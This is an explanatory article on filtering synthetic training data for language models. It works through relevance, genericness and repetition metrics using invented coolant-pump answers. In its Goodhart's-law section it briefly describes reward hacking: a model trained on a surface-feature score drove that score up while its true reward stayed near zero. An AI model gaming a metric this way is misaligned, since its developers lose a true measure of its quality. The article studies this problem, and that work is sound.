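# Filtering synthetic training data: quality metrics and how they resist gaming

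## What a filter for generated data does, and how it can fail

Synthetic data is training text generated by a model, usually a large language model, rather than collected from people. A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Developers use synthetic data to train another model or a later version of the same one, but they usually filter it first. A filter keeps or discards each text according to one or more metrics, which are numbers computed from the text as proxies for its quality.

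The company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for Arcee's Trinity models, according to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026). About 6.5 trillion of these came from web documents that a model had rewritten, for instance as questions and answers. Developers generate data partly because human text is scarce. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes a "data wall", the point at which the supply of human text limits a model and longer training no longer helps. The supply also has gaps. According to *BeyondWeb* (2025), only 2.7% of web data is conversational, although chat is a major use of the finished models.

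In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) studied preference data, where each example holds two answers and a label for the better one. They estimated that a human-labelled example costs about $1.30 and a synthetic one costs one to two cents. Models they trained on the synthetic examples improved over the first few hundred dollars of data and then levelled off. They suspect that data quality was the limit, since spending more did not improve the models further. If they are right, a developer with a cheap generator gains more from choosing examples well than from buying more of them.

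Generated text inherits the faults of the model that wrote it, such as invented facts and inconsistent reasoning, and has some of its own. The cleaning step in *SearchArt* (2026), which prepares questions for search agents, removes question-answer pairs with phrases like "according to the given text", because the reader will not have that text. It also removes refusals and overlong answers.

The share of data that filtering removes varies widely. *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (2026), a project on German law, kept 23,905 of 31,777 question-answer pairs, about three quarters. In one round of *KARL* (2026), a project on search agents, 1,218 questions survived out of 13,882 pairs, or 8.8%. Removing duplicates and overlaps with a test set eliminated almost 40% of the pairs, while the step named "quality filter" flagged only 5.8%, so the low survival rate is not a reliable measure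 of the generator's quality.

### From manual to training set

Suppose a firm owns 500 equipment manuals and wants a model to answer technicians' questions about machines. It sets up a generator (a language model and its prompts) to write 20 question-answer pairs from each manual, 10,000 in all.

The generator receives a page from a manual and a prompt to write a question that a technician might ask and an answer that the page supports. It picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt produces different question-and-answer pairs on different runs. A program then scores each pair, and those that score above a threshold go into the firm's training set.

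Filtering methods differ most in how they score texts. *Explainable Semantic Text Relations* (2025) lists several approaches. One uses the probabilities that the generator, a language model, assigns to every possible next token. The logarithm of a token's probability is its log-probability (about −0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and about −4.6 for 0.01), and the sum over a text measures how predictable the text is for that model. Other methods compare the text with its source, either by counting shared words or by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar content get similar lists. For question-answer pairs, a round-trip check gives the question to another model and discards the pair if that model cannot answer it.

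Many filters now rely on a judge, a language model prompted or trained to score or compare texts. The German-law project used one to review question-answer pairs. The judge received only the statute the generator had worked from, and it discarded a pair if the question could not be answered from the statute, if the answer brought in outside law, or if the pair duplicated another from the same passage.

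One of the firm's 10,000 questions is "Why does the coolant pump stop ten minutes after starting, and what should I do?" A generator might write the following four answers. The pump and the answers are invented.

| Answer | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Good | "The thermal cutout stops the motor at 85 °C, usually because dirt blocks the intake strainer. Switch off the power, clean the strainer, let the motor cool for 20 minutes and press the red reset button." |
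| Generic | "Unexpected stops can have many causes. Inspect the machine for wear, follow the safety instructions and call a qualified technician if the problem continues." |
| Repetitive | "The pump stops because the motor overheats. When the motor gets too hot, the pump stops. So overheating of the motor is the reason why the pump stops." |
| Echoing | "When a coolant pump stops ten minutes after starting, you should find out why the coolant pump stops. Then do what a coolant pump that stops after ten minutes requires." |

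The generic answer contains nothing false, but it would suit a lathe or a dishwasher equally well. Genericness here means how far a text would fit many other prompts, and its opposite is specificity. The repetitive answer is correct and on topic, but it gives one fact three times and leaves out what to do. Repetition can also occur across a dataset, when many texts share the same content. The echoing answer reuses most of the question's words and tells the technician nothing, but a program that measures relevance (how far a text addresses its prompt) by counting shared words will rate it highly.

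Filters in use target these faults. The judge in *FineInstructions* (2026) gives its top mark, 5, to an answer that addresses the question "without extraneous, vague, or repetitive content", and a filter for Indian languages in *BhashaKritika* (2025) removes "repetitive or generic text". Generic text seems hard to remove completely. In *BioGraphletQA* (2026), a biomedical dataset, a human expert scored question-answer pairs that a language-model filter had accepted or rejected. The accepted pairs scored much higher, but specificity was still their main weakness, with only 79% of their answers earning the top score for it.

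A filter can fail by keeping a bad text, which is a false accept, or by discarding a good one, which is a false reject. These terms only make sense if someone can tell good texts from bad ones without relying on the filter.

### The metric and the target quality

The firm wants its 10,000 pairs to produce a model that gives technicians the right help, so the target quality of a text is its usefulness for that purpose. Xie argues in *What is data quality?* that no other definition holds up. Good grammar and dense facts matter only because they make the trained model better at the tasks people will use it for, and the best data for a mathematics model differs from the best data for a legal one. Usefulness also depends on the model to be trained and on the training method. For example, the good answer about the pump would be of little use to a model that had already memorized the manual.

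A developer could measure usefulness directly by training a model on the data and testing it on real questions. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this extrinsic evaluation and notes that every change to the data requires another training run before there is any result. Nobody can do that for each of 10,000 pairs, so developers compute metrics on the texts themselves. These metrics take little compute, but the textbook describes them as "only proxies for usefulness". A dataset can pass every such check and still fail to improve the trained model, or even make it worse.

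The effect of filtering on the trained model often goes unmeasured. *KARL* reviewed some of what its quality filter had flagged and found the decisions justified, but did not compare models trained with and without the filter. Skipping that comparison is defensible given the cost, but it leaves evidence only about how the texts look to a reader, and their effect on training remains an assumption.

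### One text and a whole dataset

Manufacturers reuse pages across manuals, so if 100 of the 500 manuals cover variants of the same pump, the generator may write the good answer 100 times with small changes. Each version deserves its high score, but the trained model learns almost nothing new from the hundredth.

The usual way of scoring a dataset hides this. As Havrilla, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data*, set it out, developers score each text and take the mean:

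$$Q(D) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x \in D} Q(x)$$

Here *D* is the dataset, *n* is the number of texts in it and *Q(x)* is the score of one text. A hundred copies of an answer that scores 0.95 also have a mean score of 0.95, so the mean does not measure diversity. Havrilla and colleagues therefore treat diversity as a separate property. In their reading of the literature, quality mainly helps a trained model on tasks that resemble its training data, while diversity helps on tasks that do not, and increasing one often reduces the other.

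Xie pushes the point to its limit. Take the best document on the web and suppose that a million copies of it exist. A rule that selects the million highest-scoring documents returns that one document a million times. Removing duplicates solves this particular case, but the trouble is more general, since the worth of a text depends on what else the set contains:

$$\text{worth of } x = U(D \cup \{x\}) - U(D)$$

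where *U* is the performance of a model trained on the set. No score that a program computes from *x* alone can equal this difference for every *D*. Even the German-law reviewer, which did look for duplicates, compared only pairs from the same passage. In the pump example such a check would find nothing wrong, because each copy comes from a different manual.

A generator that follows its prompt more closely can still produce worse training data. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) had small models rewrite web pages in fixed formats, then trained new models on the output. In a sample of 1,000 texts written as mathematics problems, every text by Qwen 3 had a distinct problem and solution, as the prompt required, while only 68% of those by SmolLM2 contained a complete solution. A filter that checked the format would have kept more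 of Qwen 3's texts. Yet across four formats, models trained on SmolLM2's texts averaged 16.55 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 14.49 for models trained on Qwen 3's.

Niklaus and colleagues blame what they call template collapse, in which a generator follows its instructions so uniformly that its texts become too alike. Of Qwen 3's 1,000 texts, 115 opened with the same introductory passage, while SmolLM2's most frequent opening occurred three times. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate this effect, because SmolLM2 had also received special training in rewriting, which may account for part of its lead. Across their data, the correlation between rigid formatting and benchmark performance was a modest −0.29. The comparison establishes only that perfect format scores did not identify the better generator.

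### Goodhart's law

A metric can stop working once it becomes a target. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the observation about monetary policy in 1975. For example, when a generator writes answers without regard to word overlap, those that share many words with the question and the manual will mostly be about the right pump, so overlap is a fair sign of relevance. If someone starts to reward overlap, the easiest way to increase it is to repeat the question, and the answers that do this score highest.

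The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in the training of language models. At first, quality rises with the score. Strong optimisation then pushes the model towards kinds of text that were rare in the data used to build the metric. For such texts, the score depends mainly on surface features such as length, layout or tone, which can change while the content stays the same.

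How bad this gets depends on the size of the metric's errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) analyses mathematically what happens when one keeps only the top fraction α of candidates by score and α shrinks towards zero. If extreme errors are rare compared with extreme differences in real quality, keeping a smaller fraction continues to improve quality. As extreme errors become more common, the relation between score and quality within that fraction weakens until stricter selection no longer helps. If they are more common still, the relation turns negative, and stricter selection yields worse texts than lenient selection.

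### Four levels of optimisation pressure

Optimisation pressure is how strongly texts or models have been selected or trained for a high score on the metric. It has at least four levels, and a metric that is adequate at one level can be worthless at another.

A level 1 filter is applied once, to texts that the generator wrote without regard to the filter. In *FineInstructions*, for example, the judge scores each pair from 1 to 5, and the developers keep those that score 4 or 5. Suppose that 2% of the firm's generated answers are echoing answers, and that its metric happens to rank them above every good one. They all pass, but if the filter discards few other texts, they make up only slightly more than 2% of the training set, and the firm may never notice them. The expert scores in *BioGraphletQA* are evidence about a filter at this level.

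At level 2 the generator writes several candidates for each prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Banerjee and colleagues did this with two candidates and a judge. With the same generator and assumptions as at level 1, an echoing answer is kept whenever at least one of the *k* candidates is echoing, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98^*k*. That is 4% for two candidates, 15% for eight and 73% for sixty-four. With sixty-four candidates, a flaw that hardly mattered at level 1 appears in most of the dataset, even though the average score has gone up.

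At level 3, a person edits the prompts until more texts pass. For example, the developer might notice that answers which restate the question do well, and add an instruction to restate it. This raises the 2% itself, and the developer sees the pass rate improve with every edit. Programs can do the editing too. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a pipeline, AReaL-SEA, that generates dialogues together with automatic checks and keeps revising its own prompts. Raising a metric without raising target quality is called gaming, whether or not anyone intends it.

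At level 4, the developer trains the generator on the score using reinforcement learning. The model writes texts, a program scores them, and each training step makes texts like the high-scoring ones more likely. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* trains generators this way to write text that is informative and faithful to its source. Gaming that arises in such training is called reward hacking, and it can be nearly total. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model on a score made of surface features. Over the second half of training, that score averaged 1.02 while the true reward averaged 0.03, and answer lengths clustered at the maximum the set-up allowed.

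## Measuring relevance, genericness and repetition in a single text

The pump answers have the same faults as chatbots built in the 2010s, which said "I don't know" to almost anything, repeated themselves and ignored what the other person had just written. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) traced the dull replies to the practice of picking the most probable reply to a message, because a reply that suits any message is fairly probable after every message. For "How old are you?" their model gave "I don't know" an average log-probability of −0.79, while "Twenty-five" got −1.64. In *What makes a good conversation?*, See, Roller and colleagues (2019) measured repetition, specificity and relevance, adjusted each one in a chatbot and asked people to rate the conversations.

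Those chatbots were small networks, so their error rates are not a reliable estimate of a current generator's. The formulas are still useful, and for each one it helps to work out which worthless text would score highest.

### Similarity to the question

The cheapest measure of relevance is the cosine similarity of two embeddings:

$$\cos(q, a) = \frac{q \cdot a}{\|q\|\,\|a\|}$$

Here *q* and *a* are the lists of numbers for the question and the answer. The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the products, and the bottom divides out their lengths. The result is 1 when both lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. An embedding model is small and processes each text once, so a developer can score millions of pairs with little compute.

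A response that just repeats the question gets the top score of 1. An answer has to add something the question lacks, which usually moves its vector away from the question's and lowers its score.

This is easy to see if each text is represented by its word counts, with function words such as "the" and "what" dropped and "stop" merged with "stops". The pump question then has six words (coolant, pump, stop, ten, minute, start), each occurring once. The good answer shares only "stop" and "minute" with it. Its 20 other distinct words, such as "thermal" and "strainer", increase the denominator of the cosine but not the numerator, so it scores 2/√(6 × 28) = 0.15. The echoing answer scores 14/√(6 × 38) = 0.93. A trained embedding model reduces the effect because it places "strainer" near "pump", but an exact copy of the question still scores 1 under any such model.

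Human replies don't have high cosines either. In the conversations that See and colleagues used, the average cosine between a person's reply and the previous message was 0.17. Their unmodified chatbot answered "Do you go get coffee often" with "I do, when I am not playing the piano", a good reply with a cosine of −0.02. They then raised the probability of words that resembled the message. A moderate increase produced "I do, usually at starbucks" (0.40), and a strong one produced little more than a list of drinks (0.72).

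People who chatted with the model rated their enjoyment from 1 to 4. The average was 3.01 without any push toward relevance, 2.88 when the average cosine was 0.44, and 2.10 when it was 0.73. Part of that drop comes from the method, which promoted words one at a time and damaged the grammar. See and colleagues had also read 100 samples and preferred the moderate setting. So the ratings are weak evidence about relevance itself, but they do show that text can have a cosine above 0.7 and still be unwanted. See and colleagues also had to stop the model from reusing word pairs from the other person's messages, because otherwise it parroted the last message.

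A developer can compare the answer with the manual page instead of with the question. Echoing the question then no longer raises the score, but copying the page does.

### Round-trip and likelihood filters

In a round-trip check, a second model answers the generated question from the passage without being given the original answer. The filter keeps the question-answer pair if the two answers match.

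Shakeri, Nogueira dos Santos and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-End Synthetic Data Generation for Domain Adaptation of Question Answering Systems*, credit the method to Alberti and others (2019). They worked with answers that are short phrases from the passage, so a program can compare two answers by checking whether they are identical or by computing their F1, a score for how many words they share. Two correct answers about the strainer could differ in most of their words, so the firm would need a judge to decide whether they agree.

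The echoing answer fails this check because a second model with the manual page would name the cutout and the strainer. Trivial questions pass. Both models always answer "red" to "What colour is the reset button?", but the trained model learns very little from it. A wrong pair passes if both models make the same mistake, which is more likely when they are the same model or closely related. The check also rejects good pairs when the second model gets a hard question wrong. Shakeri and colleagues list this as a weakness, along with the computation needed to run another model on every candidate.

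Their alternative is almost free. The generator already computes a probability for every token it writes, so the filter only has to add up the logarithms for the answer:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(a_i \mid c, q, a_{<i})$$

In this formula *c* is the passage, *q* the question, *a*ᵢ the *i*-th of the answer's *N* tokens, and *a*₍<ᵢ₎ the tokens before it. The generator produced ten question-answer pairs per passage, and the filter kept the five that scored highest. The two best versions of the filter left out the probability of the question, because questions are usually longer than answers and would have dominated the sum.

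Each additional token can only lower the sum of log-probabilities, so the sum favors short answers. Shakeri and colleagues also tried the average per token, which removes that advantage, but the sum generally worked slightly better. They suspect that averaging let in longer question-answer pairs, which were more often wrong.

One of their examples is a passage about the population of the United States, with ten question-answer pairs. The lowest score (−1.86) went to "What country is considered the most populous?" with the answer "third", and the second lowest (−0.18) went to a question about two cities with the answer "California and Texas". Keeping the top five pairs removes both of these wrong pairs, but it also removes three correct ones, including a pair about the urban population that scored only slightly higher (−0.14). The three highest scores went to different wordings of the same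 question about the number of inhabitants, so the filter keeps that fact three times.

Shakeri and colleagues then measured target quality directly by training a reading model on each version of the data and testing it on human-written questions. The table gives F1 on a scale of 0 to 100 for their best generator.

| Test questions | No filter | Likelihood filter | Round-trip filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
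| Google searches | 62.61 | 65.56 | 66.45 |
| News articles | 60.10 | 59.95 | 60.79 |
| Biomedical abstracts | 58.92 | 57.76 | 57.01 |
| Film plots | 36.58 | 35.81 | 35.32 |

(Another table in the same paper gives 58.33 for the likelihood filter on biomedical questions, which is still below the figure without a filter.)

Filtering clearly helped on one test, made little difference on another and slightly hurt results on two. The comparison is a little unfair to the likelihood filter, which left about 480,000 pairs, compared with 890,000 in the unfiltered data. Even equal results would have saved training time. The quality of the generator mattered more than the choice of filter. In a separate test on Wikipedia questions, round-trip filtering raised the share of exactly correct answers from 70.3% to 77.1% for an older, weaker generator, but lowered it from 81.3% to 80.6% for the best one.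 A good generator produces fewer bad pairs to remove, so the harm from rejecting good pairs starts to outweigh the benefit of removing bad ones.

Filtering by likelihood takes less compute than round-trip filtering, and Shakeri and colleagues compared the two. They sorted pairs by likelihood, divided them into groups of 200 and computed the average round-trip F1 in each group. Average F1 rose and fell with likelihood. For single pairs the likelihood was much noisier, and a threshold strict enough to admit only perfect round-trip matches would have discarded the vast majority of the data. Likelihood therefore seems suitable for choosing among ten candidates from one passage, but poor as an absolute standard.

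### Asking a judge whether the text is relevant

A developer can also ask a language model to judge relevance. Chaudhary, Raman and Bendersky (2023), in *It's All Relative!*, generated search queries for documents and had to check which queries fit. Their prompt contained example pairs labelled "relevant" or "irrelevant", followed by the new pair. A program compared the log-probabilities of the two labels and chose the more likely one. This takes one call per pair, and the call is short because the model doesn't have to write an explanation.

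For each document, Google's PaLM 2 wrote one relevant query, which the document answers, and one irrelevant query on the same theme, which it does not. The same model then judged each query's relevance, and the filter kept only queries whose label matched the intended one. Embedding similarity would be a poor filter here, since both queries are about the document's subject. But using one model for both steps means that an error in how it interprets a document could affect both the query and the label.

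The wording of the question put to the judge also matters. A judge asked "Is this answer relevant to the question?" is likely to say yes to the echoing answer, because it is about a coolant pump that stops after ten minutes. Asking "Does the answer state a cause and an action, and does the manual page support both?" makes a yes less likely. A longer list of such criteria is called a rubric.

The reviewer in *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data*, the project on German law, worked with narrow questions of this kind. The project's generator wrote question-answer pairs at four levels of difficulty, from the plain content of a clause to cases that need several sections of a law. At the second level, the prompt banned section numbers from the question so that the trained model could not rely on matching numbers. Most rejected pairs were at the two easiest levels, where paraphrases of the same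 question were common, and all 441 pairs at the hardest level passed. The project takes this as a sign that the reviewer mainly removes noise. However, a reviewer that cannot follow an argument across several sections, and so accepts everything, would also pass all 441. Planting some wrong answers at the hardest level would show whether the reviewer can detect errors there.

### Rare words as a sign of specificity

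None of these checks is aimed at genericness. The generic pump answer is on topic, and the cheapest way to detect such text is to see how common its words are. Inverse document frequency (IDF) gives each word *w* a value:

$$\text{IDF}(w) = \log\frac{R}{c_w}$$

*R* is the number of texts in the dataset and *c*_w is the number that contain the word. See and colleagues rescaled the values to run from 0 for the most common word to 1 for the rarest, and defined a reply's specificity as the average value of its words. A program counts the words in the dataset once and then just looks up the values, so the computation is negligible.

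Suppose that the firm's 10,000 answers contain these words with the following frequencies.

| Word | Answers that contain it | IDF | Rescaled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| machine | 2,000 | 1.6 | 0.17 |
| strainer | 50 | 5.3 | 0.58 |
| Veltrax (an invented brand) | 1 | 9.2 | 1 |

The last row shows the metric's weakness. IDF measures how rare a word is, so a name that the generator has made up, which occurs nowhere else, receives the highest possible value. "Replace the Veltrax module" counts as more specific than "clean the strainer", although no such module exists. Invented figures have the same effect, because "83.7" is rarer than "85".

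At the extreme, the highest-scoring text is gibberish. When See and colleagues pushed their chatbot hard towards rare words, its reply to a law student became a string of fragments from several languages, with a score of 0.72. "That sounds like a lot of fun!" had scored 0.17. The ratings favoured the middle of the scale:

| Average specificity of the replies | Enjoyment (1 to 4) |
| --- | --- |
| 0.11 | 2.43 |
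| 0.21 | 2.99 |
| 0.40 | 2.40 |

Human replies averaged 0.21. An IDF filter therefore needs both a lower and an upper limit, and human text of the same kind is a sensible source for them.

People can also mistake rare words for substance. In a direct comparison, raters found a version with rarer words more interesting than the ordinary one 84% of the time, and "more information" was a leading reason. The raters had no way to check that information, because the chatbot was describing a life the experimenters had assigned to it. This preference is harmless in small talk, but in an answer about a machine it would favour a wrong temperature stated confidently.

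### How much the question raises the answer's probability

Li and colleagues approached genericness through probabilities. Their score, called mutual information, compares the probability of an answer after its question with its probability when no question is given:

$$\text{MI}(q, a) = \log p(a \mid q) - \log p(a)$$

A generic answer is likely with or without the question, so the difference is small. Suppose the generic pump answer has a log-probability of −12 after the question and −14 without it, a gain of 2, while the good answer has −30 and −48, a gain of 18. These are round figures, and real sums for answers of this length would usually be lower. Likelihood alone ranks the generic answer first, since −12 is higher than −30, but mutual information ranks the good answer first. The question makes the generic answer about 7 times as likely and the good one about 66 million times as likely.

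In practice, Li and colleagues multiplied the second term by a weight λ, which controls how heavily the score penalises generic text. With λ = 0.5, the generic answer scores −12 + 7 = −5 and the good one −30 + 24 = −6, so the generic answer still ranks higher. The good answer ranks higher only when λ exceeds 18/34, or about 0.53.

Subtracting log *p*(*a*) penalises any text that is probable in general, including fluent, grammatical text. Li and colleagues found that their model began to select ungrammatical replies, and they used two remedies. The first applied the penalty only to the first few words of a reply. The second generated a long list of replies by ordinary probability, then used another model to reorder the list by how well each reply predicted the message. A data filter is closer to the second remedy, because the generator has already written its candidates and most of them are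 grammatical. In the Twitter experiment, reordering made the replies much less alike, raising the number of distinct word pairs per generated word from 0.107 to 0.270.

The computation runs a language model over each answer twice, once with the question and once without. Both passes only score existing text, which takes less compute than generating it, but the developer needs access to the model's token probabilities.

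By Bayes' theorem the score can also be written the other way round:

$$\text{MI}(q, a) = \log p(q \mid a) - \log p(q)$$

The mutual information score, log *p*(*q* | *a*) − log *p*(*q*), measures how much easier the answer makes it to guess the question. Since *p*(*q* | *a*) cannot exceed 1, the score cannot exceed −log *p*(*q*). An answer reaches this maximum when it makes the question certain, as a copy of the question does. Mutual information was designed to penalize generic answers such as "I don't know", and it does, but like cosine similarity, it gives high scores to answers that repeat the question.

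The score misses fabricated details for a different reason. The digits of an invented temperature are about equally improbable with or without the question, so they barely affect the score. To penalise them, the score has to include the source. If *c* is the manual page, log *p*(*a* | *q*, *c*) − log *p*(*a* | *q*) is high for "85 °C" when the page contains that figure and low for an invented one, but it is also high for any sentence copied from the page.

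### The swap test

The guessing idea leads to a test that needs no probabilities. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) notes that "I don't know" can follow any question, which makes the original question hard to guess. A filter can use this by pairing an answer with *k* other questions from the dataset and asking a judge each time whether the answer would fit:

$$G(a) = \frac{\text{number of other questions that } a \text{ fits}}{k}$$

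*G* is close to 1 for the generic pump answer and close to 0 for the good one. With *k* = 5, the firm would pay for 50,000 calls to test its 10,000 answers, which makes this the most expensive genericness measure. But a person can read the result without training and see which other question each rejected answer fitted.

A developer who has token probabilities can replace *p*(*a*) in the mutual-information formula with the average of *p*(*a* | *q′*) over the other questions *q′*. The swap test is a rough version of the same score, since it also measures how generic an answer is relative to the dataset's own questions.

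The result depends heavily on which questions are swapped in. If they come from all 500 manuals, any answer that mentions a coolant pump passes, including the echoing one and any answer with a made-up part. If they are all about coolant pumps, good answers start to fail. For example, "Clean the strainer, let the motor cool and press reset" would fail because it is also the right answer to "Why did the pump cut out on a hot day?" The best compromise seems to be to mix near and distant questions and reject an answer only when it fits the distant ones too.

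### Repeated phrases

An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words. The simplest measure of repetition is the share of n-grams that have already occurred in the text:

$$\text{rep}_n = 1 - \frac{\text{number of distinct } n\text{-grams}}{\text{number of all } n\text{-grams}}$$

The repetitive pump answer has 27 pairs of neighbouring words, of which 21 are distinct, so its score for *n* = 2 is 6/27, or 22%. The good answer has 35 pairs and repeats one, "the motor", so it scores 3%.

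For long documents, many pipelines use rules from *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's paper on its Gopher language model. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) still applies them to web pages. Its thresholds and the share of its data it reports for each rule are as follows.

| What the rule measures | Discard above | Share in Blu-WERP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duplicate lines, as a share of all lines | 30% | 6.74% |
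| Characters in duplicate lines | 20% | 6.22% |
| Duplicate paragraphs, as a share of all paragraphs | 30% | 5.99% |
| Characters in the most frequent 2-, 3- or 4-gram | 20%, 18%, 16% | 0.3% |
| Characters in all duplicated 5- to 10-grams | 15% for *n* = 5, falling by one point per word to 10% for *n* = 10 | 13.00% |

The last rule does most of the filtering. It catches pages that repeat long runs of words exactly, such as menus, product descriptions or legal notices.

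DeepMind tested its filters by training models with 1.4 billion parameters on 5 GB samples of the data at successive stages of cleaning. Simple quality filters brought a large improvement in performance on text outside the training set, and removing duplicate documents brought another. The test is good evidence for the whole procedure on web pages. However, it did not measure the effect of the repetition rules separately from that of the other simple filters, and it involved no synthetic text.

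The thresholds suit documents of several hundred words but fit short answers badly. A technician's answer usually has one paragraph, so the rules for lines and paragraphs never apply. The n-gram rules become too strict. In an answer of 150 characters, a repeated five-word phrase of 25 characters, such as "switch off the main power", already amounts to 17%, above the limit of 15%. A developer who applies these rules to short texts has to set new limits.

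Synthetic dialogues also need a repetition score for the whole dialogue, because scoring each reply separately can miss repetition between replies. The basic version of the chatbot that See and colleagues studied repeated only 0.32% of its word pairs within a single reply, slightly less than people did (0.38%). But across the replies of one conversation it reused 46.85% of them, compared with 4.65% for people. A filter that scored each reply separately would have rated this chatbot as less repetitive than a human. When See and colleagues penalised repetition across the whole conversation, the enjoyment rating rose from 2.35 to 2.95, one of the largest gains in their study.

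### Compression

A compression program such as gzip offers another measure. It replaces each string that has occurred before with a short pointer to the earlier occurrence, so repetitive text shrinks more:

$$\text{compression ratio} = \frac{\text{size before compression}}{\text{size after compression}}$$

Suppose a text of 3,000 bytes compresses to 1,500, a ratio of 2. If an exact copy is added to the end, the text has 6,000 bytes but compresses to only a little more than 1,500, because the second half is stored almost entirely as pointers to the first. The ratio rises to nearly 4. The program is fast, doesn't require choosing *n*, and detects repeated strings longer than a few characters.

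The ratio rises with length even in good text, because a longer text gives the compressor more earlier strings to point to. Comparisons are therefore fair only between texts of similar length. The ratio is useless for answers as short as those about the pump, because the compressed file's fixed overhead largely determines it.

In *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested sets of synthetic YouTube comments with a variant that replaces each word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb, before compressing the text. Sentences with the same structure then look alike even when their words differ, so the variant can reveal a template that a generator reuses.

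N-gram metrics and ordinary compression miss paraphrased repetition because they look for repeated strings. The repetitive pump answer could be reworded as: "The pump stops because the motor overheats. Excess heat makes the drive cut out. High temperature is what shuts the unit down." This makes the same point three times, but no pair of words occurs twice.

Chatbot replies can also differ in wording yet be equally uninformative. *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization* (2018) gives "I haven't a clue" and "I couldn't tell you" as examples. Li and colleagues tried adding a method that penalises overlap between replies, but it made only the wording more varied, not the meaning, and performance did not improve.

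Comparing the embeddings of sentences within a text catches some paraphrases, because sentences with the same meaning have high cosine similarity. It requires one embedding per sentence. It also produces false positives in any text that stays on one subject. For example, "clean the strainer" and "refit the strainer" are different steps but have similar embeddings.

### The four pump answers, scored

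The table below shows how the four answers score on one metric for each property. The first column of figures is the word-count cosine with the question. The second is mutual information, with the answer's assumed log-probabilities in brackets, first after the question and then without it. The third is the share of the answer's letters and digits that fall in its most frequent word pair. A pair must occur at least twice to count, and the Gopher limit is 20%.

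The last row is a new answer, a shorter echo: "Find out why the coolant pump stops ten minutes after starting, then do what that requires."

| Answer | Relevance | Specificity | Repetition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 0.15 | 18 (−30, −48) | 10% |
| Generic | 0.11 | 2 (−12, −14) | 0% |
| Repetitive | 0.42 | 14 (−16, −30) | 23% |
| Echoing | 0.93 | 36 (−10, −46) | 24% |
| Shorter echo | 0.87 | 32 (−8, −40) | 0% |

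Mutual information identifies the generic answer, and the repetition rule catches the repetitive one. The rule also catches the original echo, but only because it happens to contain "coolant pump" three times. The shorter echo, which contains the phrase once, passes.

The shorter echo scores better than the good answer in every column, so no minimums for relevance and specificity, combined with a maximum for repetition, can keep the good answer and discard the echo. Averaging the three metrics would not help either, whatever positive weights the developer chose. Nor would adding similar metrics, if the echo also does well on them.

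An upper limit on the cosine would remove the shorter echo, and the average of 0.17 for human replies suggests that such a limit need not discard much good text. However, an echo that used synonyms could still pass. A metric that compares the answer with the manual is more reliable. In a round-trip check, a second model names the strainer and the cutout, but the echo mentions neither, so the pair fails. A judge with the manual page can reach the same result. These checks take more compute, so it makes sense to run the simpler metrics first and use model calls only on the pairs that pass.

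### Where the metrics conflict

Some good texts score low on these metrics by design. Suppose a technician asks, "May I run the pump without coolant?" and the right answer is "No." The word is common, so its IDF is low, and in the swap test it fits a large share of yes-or-no questions. Its mutual information score is also limited, because log *p*(*a* | *q*) is at most 0 and the gain is therefore at most −log *p*(*a*). If "No" has a probability of 5% without the question, it can gain at most 3, even if the question makes it certain. The generic answer gained 2, so only a threshold between 2 and 3 could separate the two, and that would be far too low to stop other generic text.

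The round-trip check accepts "No" when the second model agrees, but two models that guessed at random between yes and no would agree half of the time. One solution is to ask the generator for a reason, as in "No, the coolant also lubricates the shaft seal," so that the metrics have more text to measure. However, a model trained on such data may never learn to give a short answer.

Copying is harder to classify as a fault, because some projects require it. An answer that reproduces a paragraph of the manual has a very high cosine similarity with the page. It has few repeated phrases if the manual has few, and it will probably pass a round-trip check, since the second model reads the same paragraph. Yet a dataset of such answers is nearly useless to a firm that wants its model to explain things in plain words. Shakeri and colleagues, however, were training a reading model that had to find answers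 in the passage, so they discarded every pair whose answer did not occur there word for word, which removed 10 to 15% of the samples.

Useful text can also need repetition. See and colleagues set a chatbot to ask a question in every reply, but with the repetition penalty switched on, it asked one in only 80% of them. The penalty had blocked word pairs such as "do you" and "what is", which many questions need. When they applied the penalty only to the choice among finished replies, the rate rose to 99.5%. The same problem arises in maintenance instructions. A procedure that tells the technician to switch off the power before each of four steps will count as repetitive under any n-gram rule, and a generator that learns to vary the wording of that safety instruction makes the text worse.

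## Scoring quality with classifiers and language-model judges

A person can distinguish a repeated safety instruction from padding, and a language model often can too, but a formula that counts word pairs can't. To build a judge filter, a developer writes a prompt that contains the text and describes what counts as good. A language model replies with a score or a choice, and a program uses the reply to keep or discard the text.

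### Single scores, comparisons and rubrics

The simplest judge gives each text one score. *FineInstructions*, which turns web documents into question-answer pairs, uses a ready-made judge model called Flow Judge, with 3.8 billion parameters. On its scale of 1 to 5, an irrelevant answer gets a 1, and the filter keeps pairs that score at least 4. The judge runs once per pair, and the same threshold applies to the whole dataset. But the score combines relevance, specificity and repetition. A vague answer and a repetitive one may both get a 3, so the developer can't tell from the score which fault to fix in the generator.

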